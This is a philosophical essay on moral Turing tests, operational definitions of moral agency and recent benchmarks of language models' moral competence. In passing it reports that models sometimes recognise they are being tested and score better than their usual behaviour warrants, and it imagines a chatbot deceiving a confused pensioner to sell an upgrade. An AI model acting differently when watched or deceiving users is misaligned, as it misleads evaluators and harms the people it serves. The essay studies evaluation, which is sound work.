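Some of these objections would defeat any behavioural test that claims to *guarantee* moral agency. A moral zombie behaves exactly like a moral agent by definition, and a long enough lookup table could pass any test of fixed length. Adding more questions doesn't solve either problem. If zombies aren't moral agents, or if Block is right about his machine, then Bohn is wrong to treat the moral Turing test as strictly sufficient. But being able to imagine a zombie doesn't make it likely that we have met one, so behaviour can still be good evidence of moral agency.

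Other objections only show that a particular test is too easy, which a longer test with more suspicious judges would fix. Block describes a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist. It had about two hundred lines of code and picked out words such as "father" to decide what to say next. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately, but it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

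Véliz has a similar worry about rules. A programmer who wants a robot not to cause suffering might tell it not to make people cry. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate children until someone added an exception, and it would go wrong again in the next unforeseen situation. If she is right, judges can identify such a machine by giving it unfamiliar cases.

Shevlin worries that engineers who know what a test measures will build machines that do those things and little else. Danaher replies that people can cheat tests of any mental capacity. For instance, some beat the traditional lie detector by controlling their breathing and clenching their muscles. He recommends using varied criteria and updating them, so a test that was hard to cheat when new may need replacing later.

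Keshet's example of the promises could also become part of a test. A judge could show a model both of its answers, ask it to reconcile them, and check a week later whether its position was the same. A model that did this well would undermine his claim that models can't reconcile what they say. He still wouldn't be persuaded that the model had committed itself to anything, because he thinks even a perfect simulation of reasoning involves no commitment.

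## Imitation, and tests of the reasoning behind moral answers

A machine might simulate moral reasoning without doing any, and the moral Turing test seems poorly suited to detecting this, because a machine passes it by simulating a person. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016) that a test based on imitation is vulnerable to deception, poor reasoning and inferior conduct, even when judges read about actions instead of holding a conversation.

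Suppose a robot hands out medicines on a hospital ward and never forgets a patient's allergy, though nurses occasionally do. To avoid failing the Moral Turing Test (MTT) for its good conduct, it would have to make an occasional mistake or pretend to have made one. It also wouldn't need good reasons for its choices. If the judge asked why it chose a drug, it could answer, "That's what we usually give," since a tired nurse might say the same. It could pass the comparative Moral Turing Test (cMTT) with the same reasons.

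Arnold and Scheutz want designers to *verify* the machine instead. Its decisions would follow from explicit norms that people can inspect, and this reasoning would reliably predict what it will do. The medicine robot might have two rules: never give a drug to a patient who is allergic to it, and never give a drug without a doctor's order unless the patient will otherwise die. These rules depend on three yes-or-no facts (allergy, order, danger of death), so there are only eight possible situations, and an engineer can check them all. In two of them the patient is dying and allergic to the drug, and the engineer can see in advance that the robot will do nothing. Verification doesn't settle whether it *should* do nothing. People still have to choose the norms, but they can see how the robot will act on them.

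### Whether anyone can verify a language model

A language model computes its answers from billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to translate those numbers into a complete set of norms that an engineer could check. Many models now write out some reasoning before they answer. People can read this reasoning, but it is more text from the same model and may leave out whatever determined the answer.

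A designer could put the model inside a system that is easier to verify. The model would read the patient's notes and report any allergy, and a short program would apply the two rules. The engineer could then check the program in all eight situations, but the robot might still kill somebody if the model missed the word "penicillin" on page nine of the notes. That still leaves the model's ability to notice what matters, which researchers can test but not verify.

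### Performance and competence

Testers who can't read a model's norms can still try to find out what its answers depend on. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, sets out how they might do so. It distinguishes moral performance, which the cMTT measures, from moral competence, the capacity to produce morally acceptable outputs because of the morally relevant considerations. If two chatbots advise a father not to read his daughter's diary, one because the diary is private and the other because that is the usual answer in advice columns, they perform equally well but only the first is morally competent.

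Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these two chatbots apart the facsimile problem. Asking for reasons won't solve it, because a model can also imitate the reasons given in advice columns. Models have in effect memorised the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed Haas's co-author, the philosopher Joshua May. The researchers therefore propose *adversarial* tests, which use unfamiliar cases designed so that a model that guesses the expected answer will get it wrong. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relied on familiar associations might condemn this as incest without taking into account whether anyone had sex with a relative.

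Another difficulty, which they call moral multidimensionality, is that a moral judgment can depend on many features of a situation, while other features should make no difference. May's example is lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week should not affect the judgment. A tester could write four versions of one story, in which a man lies to his wife about either a party or an affair, on either a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model's verdict should change with the reason for the lie but not with the day. Such results could be *confirmatory*, meaning that they give positive evidence of competence as well as failing to expose an imitation.

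Testers also have to vary the form of the question. Haas and colleagues describe research in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Language models also sometimes recognise that a question is part of a test. A model that behaves better in those cases will score higher than its usual behaviour warrants.

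The remaining difficulty is moral pluralism. Values and customs vary between cultures, so there may be no single set of right answers for a model that people use worldwide. Haas and colleagues suggest that a global initiative may be necessary to develop tests for particular cultures. Such tests are hard to design because a tester has to decide which features are relevant before checking whether a model responds to them, and cultures also disagree about which features are relevant. Whether the liar is the woman's husband or her younger brother may matter a great deal in one culture and hardly at all in another.

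Passing such tests wouldn't prove competence. Block's imaginary machine looks up its replies in a table, which could contain the right reply to every version of the story about the lie. But an imitator is less likely to get forty unfamiliar variations right than four familiar ones, so passing the forty is better evidence of competence. May doesn't think current systems are competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

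Until recently, few researchers had tested for anything like this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with some reference answer. Only 33 had models justify their answers, and only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. Just one required models to extract the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. Almost all the others used cases in which somebody had already picked out those details.

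### Finding and weighing what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to score the steps that lead to a verdict. They gave people and models a short case and asked them to list its morally relevant features, say how important each one is, explain why it matters, reach a conclusion, and name anything else they would need to know. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.

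Their first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research. In one, a technology reviewer has to decide whether to criticise a product that may harm its users, when criticism could damage the company's reputation. Twenty-two members of the public each answered three cases, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Another 590 people compared answers in pairs and chose the one that did better on each of the five tasks.

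The researchers turned these choices into a score for each model, called a Bradley–Terry coefficient and written *β*, with the human answers fixed at zero. According to this method, the probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*)).

A coefficient of zero means an even chance. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, a chance of about 58 per cent. Three other models also did reliably better than the humans on that task. No model did reliably worse than the humans on any of the five tasks.

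In the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases, removing words that signal a moral issue, such as "steal", and adding morally irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models were reliably worse than members of the public at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means its chance of winning a comparison fell from about 53 to 41 per cent. Gemini scored −0.21 and DeepSeek −0.14. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. None of the models differed reliably from the humans in giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and Gemini was better at spotting missing information.

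Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, and conclude that ready-made cases make the models look better than they are. That may well be right, but the lower scores can't be attributed to the irrelevant details alone. The new cases also lacked the moral vocabulary of the old ones, and the models couldn't have seen them in training. The judges had changed too, from mostly North American to mostly British. Any of these differences might have lowered the models' scores.

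It is also unclear how well the judges could recognise better answers. The second experiment included answers from professional moral philosophers, again keeping only the best answer to each case, and the judges didn't reliably prefer them to the public's on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may be no better than other people at this, or the judges may have been unable to recognise a better answer, in which case their low opinion of Claude's is harder to interpret. In a version published in 2026, Kilov and colleagues add that in the first experiment 72.4 per cent of raters, on average, sided with the majority on each comparison. This was reliably better than chance, but with about a dozen raters per comparison, about 61 per cent would have sided with the majority if they had all tossed coins.

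### A low score and a new marking scheme

Written marking schemes are an alternative to asking judges which answer they prefer. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas, each with its own list of criteria for what a good analysis should include. People with philosophical training wrote the criteria, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each one. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, a commentary on the results, reports that models averaged 77.5 per cent on avoiding harmful recommendations but 41.5 per cent on integrating competing considerations.

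Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. They note that the philosophers wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays, and an essay that mentioned every consideration would be a poor one. So they asked the models to write criteria too. On a sample of 100 cases, the lists from three leading models captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the content of the human lists. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89.0 per cent, while its essays on the same cases scored 70.9.

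The small models did surprisingly well. Llama 3.1 8B, whose essays scored 53.5, captured 86.2 per cent of the human content, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have the moral knowledge they need. The result might also mean that writing lists is too easy to separate good reasoners from bad ones, or that the automatic judge's scoring is lenient.

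Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared in only the human list or only the model's, using 100 cases chosen because the human lists seemed richest in points the models had missed. Across 11 models, they counted 5,748 points that only a model made and 2,542 that only a human made. But 2,559 of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, such as separating facts from assumptions. Humans made slightly more of the extra points about consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 to the models' 878.

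Finally, Zhu and Lazar looked at the wording of the human criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without tying them to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria broke this rule and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro checked. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

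More general criteria are easier to satisfy. If the criterion for the case of the neglected cat is "Honestly explains why telling the neighbour is suitable and humane", an answer that says only "You could tell her" will fail. It will pass if the criterion is "Considers telling the neighbour". The new wording is fairer to an answer that recommends something else for good reasons, but it also rewards one that mentions telling the neighbour without considering the option further. With the rewritten criteria, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B scored 89.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the benchmark barely distinguished between them.

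Zhu and Lazar have a good case that the original scores don't show models to be bad at moral reasoning, but a weaker one that the new scores show them to be good at it. No philosophers wrote essays for comparison, as Zhu and Lazar acknowledge, so nobody knows whether 60 per cent under the original criteria would be better or worse than a person could do.

### When the format changes the score

A model can mention a consideration without using it. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) make this point about MoReBench and argue more generally that existing tests tend to measure what a model values, but should also measure whether it can apply a moral principle. Caring about harm, for instance, doesn't settle what to do about it. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while a Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent.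 A model could match the public's concern about harm perfectly and still be unable to follow either line of reasoning.

The same researchers built a small test of that ability, which they describe in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026). They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three major ethical theories. A model had to supply the conclusion when it saw the premises, or the premises when it saw the conclusion. Its score, known as F1, combined precision (the share of its claims that were correct) with recall (the share of the correct claims that it found):

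F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1, but a model could find the right answer and still score low, because the instructions told it to include every conclusion that the premises supported. A model that listed four possible conclusions, including the right one, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, so its F1 would be 0.4. Models also lost marks when they split a claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two, because neither part fully matched the original.

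Kierans and colleagues then changed the instructions for five newer models. When they told the models how many premises to find, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the premise questions rose from 0.510 to 0.662, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.488 to 0.665. When they asked for only the single most likely conclusion, GPT-5.1's score rose to 0.667 but Gemini's fell to 0.200. A ranking based on the second instruction would make Gemini look far less able than one based on the first, although its ability hadn't changed.

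Kierans and colleagues also removed the passage that contained the argument, leaving only the premises. This barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them. They infer that the models had already learned these famous arguments. If so, part of the score measures memory, and a better instruction won't fix that. No humans took the test, so it is also hard to know what a good score would be.

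### Adding irrelevant details

Human answers are expensive to collect, and a language model needs moral sensitivity itself to grade it in other models. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, avoid both problems by comparing each model with itself. A model that understands a case should still pick out the same morally relevant features when someone adds a morally irrelevant detail.

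Researchers used GPT-5.4 to generate 1,000 short cases covering a wide range of moral concerns, then added five kinds of noise. Three were unrelated stories with a negative, neutral or positive emotional tone, one was irrelevant detail within the case, and one was an unrelated earlier conversation. Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each version.

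To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that represents the meaning of a text as 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so two texts score 1 if their arrows point in the same direction. For each feature on one list, the researchers found the most similar feature on the other list, and then they averaged the similarity scores.

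Noise usually changed how many features a model listed, but average similarity stayed between 0.80 and 0.86. The researchers set a lower limit for each model by measuring the similarity between its answers to unrelated cases, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. These models all stayed well above their own limits in every condition. A much weaker model, with half a billion parameters, fell to about the limit or below it in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least a gross failure.

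The average similarity score might not reveal that a model has missed one important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean case and finds nine of them again in the noisy version, each with a similarity of 0.88. It misses the tenth, which is that the patient is a child, and the closest item on its new list scores only 0.50. The average is still 0.842, well within the range that Kilov and colleagues found, even though the missing feature could change what anyone ought to do.

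Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. A model that answered every case with "consider everyone's well-being and be honest" would be perfectly stable. Their evidence that models do well on clean cases comes from earlier research, including the comparisons with human answers whose weaknesses are discussed above.

### Whether a model's choices form a ranking

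Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, test choices instead of lists. Suppose a model says that kicking a dog is worse than betraying a friend, betraying a friend is worse than insulting a judge, and insulting a judge is worse than kicking a dog. The model might explain each verdict well, but no ranking of the acts from worst to least bad fits all three verdicts. Choices that fit a ranking are *transitive*. Wasson and colleagues argue that a model can't be weighing the wrongness of acts if its choices aren't transitive.

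The researchers used seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. Each set contained one example of each kind, which gave 21 pairs, and the model had to say which act in each pair was worse. There were six sets of decreasing severity, and the researchers presented each with the pairs in both orders, so the five models produced 60 sets of choices. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer before it wrote anything, instead of asking the same question many times.

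Because these are probabilities, a set can count as transitive in several ways. The weakest standard requires a single ranking that the model follows with a probability of at least 0.5 on every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 met this standard. When the researchers raised the required probability to 0.9, only eight did, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

They also allowed for a model that holds several rankings and uses a different one each time, which might be desirable in a system that serves people with different values. This still limits the probabilities. If the model always rates kicking the dog as worse than the betrayal, and the betrayal as worse than the insult, then all its rankings must place kicking the dog above the insult, so its answers about those two can't vary. Only 13 sets fitted some mixture of rankings.

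The models' choices fitted a ranking, the weakest condition, in 36 of 60 sets. That is far more often than random choices would, since choosing at random in each of the 21 pairs would produce a ranking only about once in 416 sets. However, a model could meet this condition without weighing the wrongs against each other. If the researchers always listed the seven wrongs in the same order, a model that always chose the first option would produce a perfect ranking, which would reverse when they reversed the pairs.

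Something like this may have happened in places. Reversing the order of the options in each pair changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. Averaging hid these order effects. If a model picks the dog with probability 0.9 when it is listed first and 0.3 when it is listed second, the average is 0.6, which looks like a mild but steady preference. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the sets for each model, four of the five models had a clear ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as most people do. For each of those four, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual rankings.

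The method required the models to answer without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the models' choices more orderly. It also relied on probabilities that Claude's developer doesn't release, so the study excluded Claude.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, study choices in a setting closer to real use. In one of their three scenarios, a model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a spill. The researchers wrote the scenario in five equivalent wordings and at five levels of harm, the worst of which involved a nearby school, and ran each combination 100 times.

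Libert and colleagues set four requirements for how a model decides whether to intervene, without saying which choice is right. The wording should make no difference, and rising harm, if it has any effect, should push the model steadily in one direction. The model also shouldn't act at random, and it should choose an option that everyone concerned prefers and the relevant authorities permit. None of the nine models met these requirements across all three scenarios. At a single level of harm, changing the wording could alter how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points.

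The demand that a model be decisive is the most debatable of these, because both courses of action were meant to be morally defensible. A model that chose each half the time might be reflecting real disagreement among people. A 99-point swing caused by wording is much harder to excuse.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to call moral competence. *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that each new instrument uses a different definition, which leads to different conclusions. The more encouraging recent results come mostly from asking models to list what matters, while the discouraging ones come from asking them to decide. Both sets of results could be right if models are like a hospital administrator who can list every consideration in a dispute about a ward closure but then supports whichever side spoke last.

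The emotional stories in the 2026 sensitivity study give this explanation some support. They came from earlier work by Shaw and colleagues. According to Zhu and Lazar, such distractions shifted models' moral judgments in that work by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. In the sensitivity study, the stories left the content of the models' lists mostly unchanged. The two studies may also differ in other ways, so this evidence is weak.

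The two studies led by Kilov disagree more directly, since in both, models had to find relevant features among irrelevant ones. But a model did badly in the 2025 study if judges preferred a human's list, and in the 2026 study only if its own list changed. A model that always overlooked the same kind of feature could therefore fail by the earlier standard and pass by the later one. The models in the 2026 study were also newer, and the researchers had set them to reason at length. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to give the same models the same cases with and without the irrelevant details, collect human answers to both versions, and have judges compare all the answers without knowing who wrote them.

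Reasoning at length could also explain some of the contrast between the sensitivity study and the transitivity test, which didn't allow it. It can't explain all of it, because Zhu and Lazar's small models also wrote good lists. Kierans and colleagues also found that changing only the instructions can raise or lower a score substantially. Any single figure for a language model's moral competence therefore deserves some suspicion until other researchers have tried the same test in another format.

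### Competence and agency

Suppose a model passes all these tests in every format, and everyone agrees that it is morally competent. Haas and colleagues think such evidence would help justify moral attributions, and Semler's objection that existing systems have too little competence would not apply to this model.

But most philosophers require more than competence. The tests bear on moral concepts, responsiveness to reasons and understanding, but they don't show that a model's outputs are *actions* or help settle the dispute about consciousness. They also don't show that anyone should hold the model responsible. Snoswell and colleagues say that when they write about what a model ought to do, they mean that a failure could justify blaming its user or developer.

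A model may also understand morality without acting on it. Snoswell and colleagues treat understanding and behaviour as two senses of competence, and think that models are much better at the first. Most of the tests measure only understanding. A model that explains perfectly why it shouldn't deceive a confused pensioner may still deceive her to sell an upgrade if its instructions encourage that. We would call a person who did this a hypocrite, and blame them more for knowing better. The same judgement applies to the model only if it is a moral agent, which we can't determine from its explanation.

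Failing the tests wouldn't rule out agency either. Wasson and colleagues note that people's moral choices can also reverse when the order or wording of the options changes. If a juror changes her mind about which of two crimes is worse because the lawyer described them in a different order, she is inconsistent but still responsible for her verdict.

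## What follows from fixing moral agency by an operational definition

People who dispute whether a test detects moral competence or only a good imitation of it assume that the test could be wrong. A strict operationist rejects that assumption. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". If that is true of moral agency, a machine that passes the right test is a moral agent, and it makes no sense to ask whether it only resembles one.

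Bridgman had practical reasons for this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his laboratory produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before. The existing gauges broke down, so he had to ask what a figure for pressure meant when no instrument could measure it. He was also impressed by Einstein, who had shown that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought physicists could have seen this possibility earlier if they had asked how to check whether such events were simultaneous.

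Bridgman's main example is length. People measure a house by laying a rod along it end over end and counting, but they have to work out the distance to a star from light. He considers these two sets of operations and therefore two concepts, which strictly should have different names. He would let scientists use one name if the two methods gave the same figures wherever both could be applied, but only as a convenience.

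### Three tests and three concepts

By Bridgman's rule, the MTT, the cMTT and Floridi and Sanders's test define three different things. An "MTT-agent" is something judges can't distinguish from a person by its moral answers, while a "cMTT-agent" is something they don't reliably find less moral than a person. GPT-4 failed a modified MTT and passed a modified cMTT with the same answers, so it is a cMTT-agent but not an MTT-agent, which is not a contradiction. Floridi and Sanders's futuristic thermostat is a third kind of agent, and would fail the MTT.

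There would soon be many more than three kinds. Bridgman held that experimenters may not ignore even a trivial-looking detail of a procedure until experiments show that it makes no difference. A five-minute MTT and an afternoon-long one would therefore define different concepts until somebody showed that their results agree. The number of judgments certainly matters, since the same machine can pass with a hundred and fail with a thousand.

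The definition removes the contradiction, but it leaves unanswered the question that made people want a test. Learning that a machine is a cMTT-agent doesn't tell a hospital whether it can blame the machine for a death. Someone would still have to argue that people can blame cMTT-agents, and the definition doesn't supply that argument. People also use the term "moral agent", or the idea behind it, in courtrooms and everyday quarrels, where nobody runs a test. Bridgman later retreated from equating meanings with operations, which he said in 1938 was "obviously going too far when taken out of context" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

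### The spoon that nobody tested

Even a single test causes problems if it is meant to be a complete definition. Suppose that something is a moral agent if and only if, whenever it takes the test, it passes. In elementary logic, "if it takes the test, it passes" is a material conditional, which is false only when something takes the test and doesn't pass. A spoon that never takes the test is therefore a moral agent under this definition. A company could also ensure that its chatbot met the definition by never letting anyone test it.

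The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described this problem in *Testability and Meaning* (1936), using the word "soluble". If "soluble" means "dissolves whenever it is put into water", then a wooden match that burned up without ever touching water counts as soluble, even though wood doesn't dissolve.

One could instead define a moral agent as something that has taken the test and passed. This excludes the spoon, but it also excludes every person who has not taken the test, including everyone who died before 2000. Carnap considered both kinds of definition and thought a scientist would want neither, because one applies the defined term to every untested case and the other applies it to none.

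Defining a moral agent as something that *would* pass the test if it took it excludes a spoon. But Carnap's logical language could not express "would", and the definition also needs further conditions. A surgeon under anaesthetic would fail if somebody tested her now, yet she is still a moral agent. We would have to add that she must be awake, sober, able to read the questions and willing to answer them, and then explain how we know what an untested machine would do in the corresponding conditions.

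Carnap's own repair was to move the test to the front. Let *T*(*x*, *t*) mean that *x* takes the test at time *t*, *P*(*x*, *t*) that it passes at that time, and *A*(*x*) that it is a moral agent. The faulty definition is

*A*(*x*) if and only if, for every *t*, [*T*(*x*, *t*) → *P*(*x*, *t*)].

The repaired version is

for every *x* and *t*, *T*(*x*, *t*) → [*A*(*x*) if and only if *P*(*x*, *t*)].

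Under the operational definition, something that takes the test is a moral agent if and only if it passes. Carnap called a statement of this form a bilateral reduction sentence. It doesn't determine whether something that never takes the test, such as a spoon, is a moral agent, so it gives only part of the meaning of "moral agent".

People can then fill in more of the meaning as they learn more. For the match, Carnap suggests adding the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have been in water without dissolving, so the burnt match wasn't soluble. The law comes from observation, but Carnap points out that applying it to things nobody has tested, or can test, is partly a decision about how to use the word.

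A similar law for software might hold that two exact copies of a program, running with the same settings, are either both moral agents or neither. Testing one copy would then settle the matter for all of them. It is less clear how to treat two chatbots that use the same underlying model but have different instructions from their operators. One may protect a customer's medical records while the other sells them. A tester who has examined only the first must decide whether the law covers the second, because sharing a model isn't enough to settle the question.

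The repaired sentence has its own problem when test results vary. Carnap says that a single sentence of this kind states a convention and asserts nothing about the facts. But in his version for solubility, only the test has a date, so the sentence implies that anything that passes once will pass whenever it is tested. A moral test with human judges is unlikely to give such consistent results. Suppose judges identify a machine correctly 55 per cent of the time on average, and it fails the MTT if a panel makes fifty-nine or more correct identifications in a hundred. It will fail with about one panel in four, and two panels will give opposite verdicts more than a third of the time. When they do, the sentence implies that the machine both is and isn't a moral agent. Giving agency a date would remove the contradiction, but the machine could then become a moral agent merely because a different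 panel judged it.

### GPT-4 and the two definitions

Most scientific terms have more than one test. Carnap's example is the strength of an electric current, which physicists can measure by the heat in the wire, the movement of a magnetic needle, or the amount of silver that the current separates out of a solution. Each method can have its own reduction sentence. Together, these sentences imply that a certain movement of the needle always goes with a certain amount of silver, which is a claim about the world that doesn't mention current.

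Now give "moral agent" two reduction sentences, with *T*₁ and *P*₁ for taking and passing the MTT, and *T*₂ and *P*₂ for the cMTT:

*T*₁ → (*A* if and only if *P*₁)

*T*₂ → (*A* if and only if *P*₂).

If the two tests each fully define moral agency for whatever takes them, anything that takes both must pass both or fail both. GPT-4 took modified versions of both and passed only one. It would then be a moral agent by one definition and not by the other, so one definition would have to be abandoned. Whether there is a contradiction depends on whether passing each test is a necessary condition for moral agency, a sufficient condition, or both.

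| How someone uses the two tests | What follows about GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Each gives a full definition of the same term | It is a moral agent and it is not |
| Passing either is sufficient | It is a moral agent |
| Passing both is necessary | It is not a moral agent |
| Passing the MTT is sufficient and passing the cMTT is necessary | Nothing follows |
| They define two different terms | It is an agent of one kind and not of the other |

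If passing either test is sufficient but not necessary for moral agency, GPT-4's failure on the MTT doesn't show that it lacks moral agency, and the contradiction disappears. But its pass on the cMTT would still make it a moral agent, based on ten short answers about other people's conduct. Few philosophers would accept that, and adding a third sufficiency test couldn't help, since it could only make more things moral agents. Bohn claims sufficiency only for the MTT, so on his view neither result shows whether GPT-4 can act morally.

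The mixed arrangement in the fourth row resembles what Carnap called a reduction pair, in which one experiment can show that a thing has a property and another can show that it lacks it. Cases that neither experiment settles remain undecided until somebody finds a further test. This arrangement has two drawbacks, though it may look like the wisest way to treat GPT-4. It implies a claim about the world, that nothing will ever pass the MTT and fail the cMTT, but the invented machine that would blame the neglected cat's thinness on a poor appetite did both. The arrangement would also mean that a thief who lost the cMTT to a saint was not a moral agent.

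A defender of the two full definitions could reply that GPT-4 never took the MTT. The judges couldn't question it, so Carnap's condition *T*₁ was not met and the first sentence doesn't apply to GPT-4. This is a fair point about that experiment, but the problem could still arise with a machine that took both tests. Allen, Varner and Zinser devised the cMTT for machines that fail the MTT by behaving too well, so they expected the two tests to give conflicting results.

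Carnap thought reduction sentences had a great advantage over definitions because scientists who adopt a full definition and later learn more have to replace it with an incompatible one, whereas they need only add to a set of reduction sentences. But adding a new test is enough only if its results don't conflict with those of the old ones. Carnap recognised that a set of reduction sentences can make a language inconsistent if the factual claim it implies conflicts with the accepted laws. After GPT-4's results, anyone who had adopted both sentences would have to withdraw or restrict at least one of them, and logic doesn't determine which.

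### Hempel's objection

Bridgman would have avoided all this by using two words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel objected in 1966 that this policy would produce endless concepts of length and temperature, and would defeat one of the main aims of science, a simple and unified account of what happens. If temperature by mercury and temperature by gas were different concepts, nobody could apply a law about one to the other without testing it again. Similarly, a hospital could not use a discovery that MTT-agents usually keep their promises to judge a machine that had passed only the cMTT.

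Hempel pictured scientific concepts as knots in a net, with laws as the threads between them. As scientists discover more laws, they often have to change the operations they first used to define a concept, so that the net stays simple. A definition that nobody may change would prevent them from simplifying the net in this way.

He had also argued in 1954 that Carnap's repair was too narrow. If a sentence can give part of a term's meaning, there is no reason to insist on one form of sentence or to introduce terms one at a time. A set of sentences can give meaning to a whole group of terms by connecting them with each other and with what people observe. This suits moral agency well, because "moral agent", "intention" and "blame" seem to depend on each other. We blame a man more for stepping on someone's foot deliberately than for doing it by accident, and if he drops a suitcase on the foot,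 we don't blame the suitcase. An account of moral agency that mentioned only test results would leave out these connections.

Bridgman reasonably answered Hempel that different operations might all measure one aspect of reality, but that somebody had to show this rather than assume it. He seems to have been right about the MTT and the cMTT, since there was never much reason to expect their results to agree. But if neither test measures moral agency, giving separate names to what they measure doesn't tell us how to find out which machines are moral agents.

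### Judging a test by its connections

Many of the qualities psychologists measure, such as anxiety, have no agreed standard against which to check a test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call such a quality a construct, meaning an attribute that people are assumed to have and that affects their test performance. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures that attribute. To assess this, a psychologist states the laws that should connect the construct with other constructs and with observable behaviour, then checks the predictions that follow. Cronbach and Meehl call this system of laws a nomological network.

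Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also be related to tenseness in other settings, and in the example they are. They correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.68 with another anxiety scale. The scores aren't related to career plans, as they should be if the test measured ambition. None of these findings defines anxiety, but together they make it much more likely that the test measures it.

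The cMTT needs the same checks, because GPT-4 may have passed it because of its writing style. If the test measures moral performance, a machine should keep its lead when an editor makes its answers as short and plain as the human ones, and lose it when an editor keeps the elegant wording but removes the morally important point. Machines that score well should also behave better. For example, a high-scoring chatbot should be less likely to deceive a confused pensioner when it is trying to sell her something.

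Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching. If lessons raise pupils' test scores, the test may still be a good measure of intellectual functioning, provided their schoolwork improves too; otherwise it is a poor one. Developers coach language models continually, so a tester could compare a model's conduct before and after training that raised its cMTT score. If the model's score rose but it deceived pensioners as often as before, the test would be measuring something that matters much less.

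Another way to check a test is to compare groups that should score differently. For example, a questionnaire about attitudes to the church gained support because churchgoers scored differently from other people. A test of moral agency should at least separate ordinary adults from toddlers, but not honest adults from thieves. The cMTT would probably do badly on the second comparison, which can be made without a complete theory of agency.

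Cronbach and Meehl say that when two tests of one construct disagree, the disagreement alone can't show whether the fault lies in the first test, the second, or the construct. GPT-4's style may have hurt its result on the MTT or helped it on the cMTT, or moral agency may not be a single attribute. Only further findings can decide between these explanations. If several tests form two clusters, with strong correlations within each and weak ones between them, that is a reason to divide the construct. Parthemore and Whitby's map, with its separate dimensions, would then seem more natural than a single pass mark.

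People can agree that a test measures a construct only if they accept roughly the same network, and this limit of the method matters more for moral agency than for most psychological constructs. Cronbach and Meehl imagine that A uses "aggressiveness" to mean attacking people, while B also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that a test picks up repressed hostility will persuade B that the test is valid and A that it isn't. Suppose scientists somehow established that a machine that passed a moral test with distinction had never felt anything. Floridi and Sanders could accept this without changing their minds about the machine, but Véliz would conclude that the test was defective, because in her network moral agency requires the capacity for pleasure and pain.

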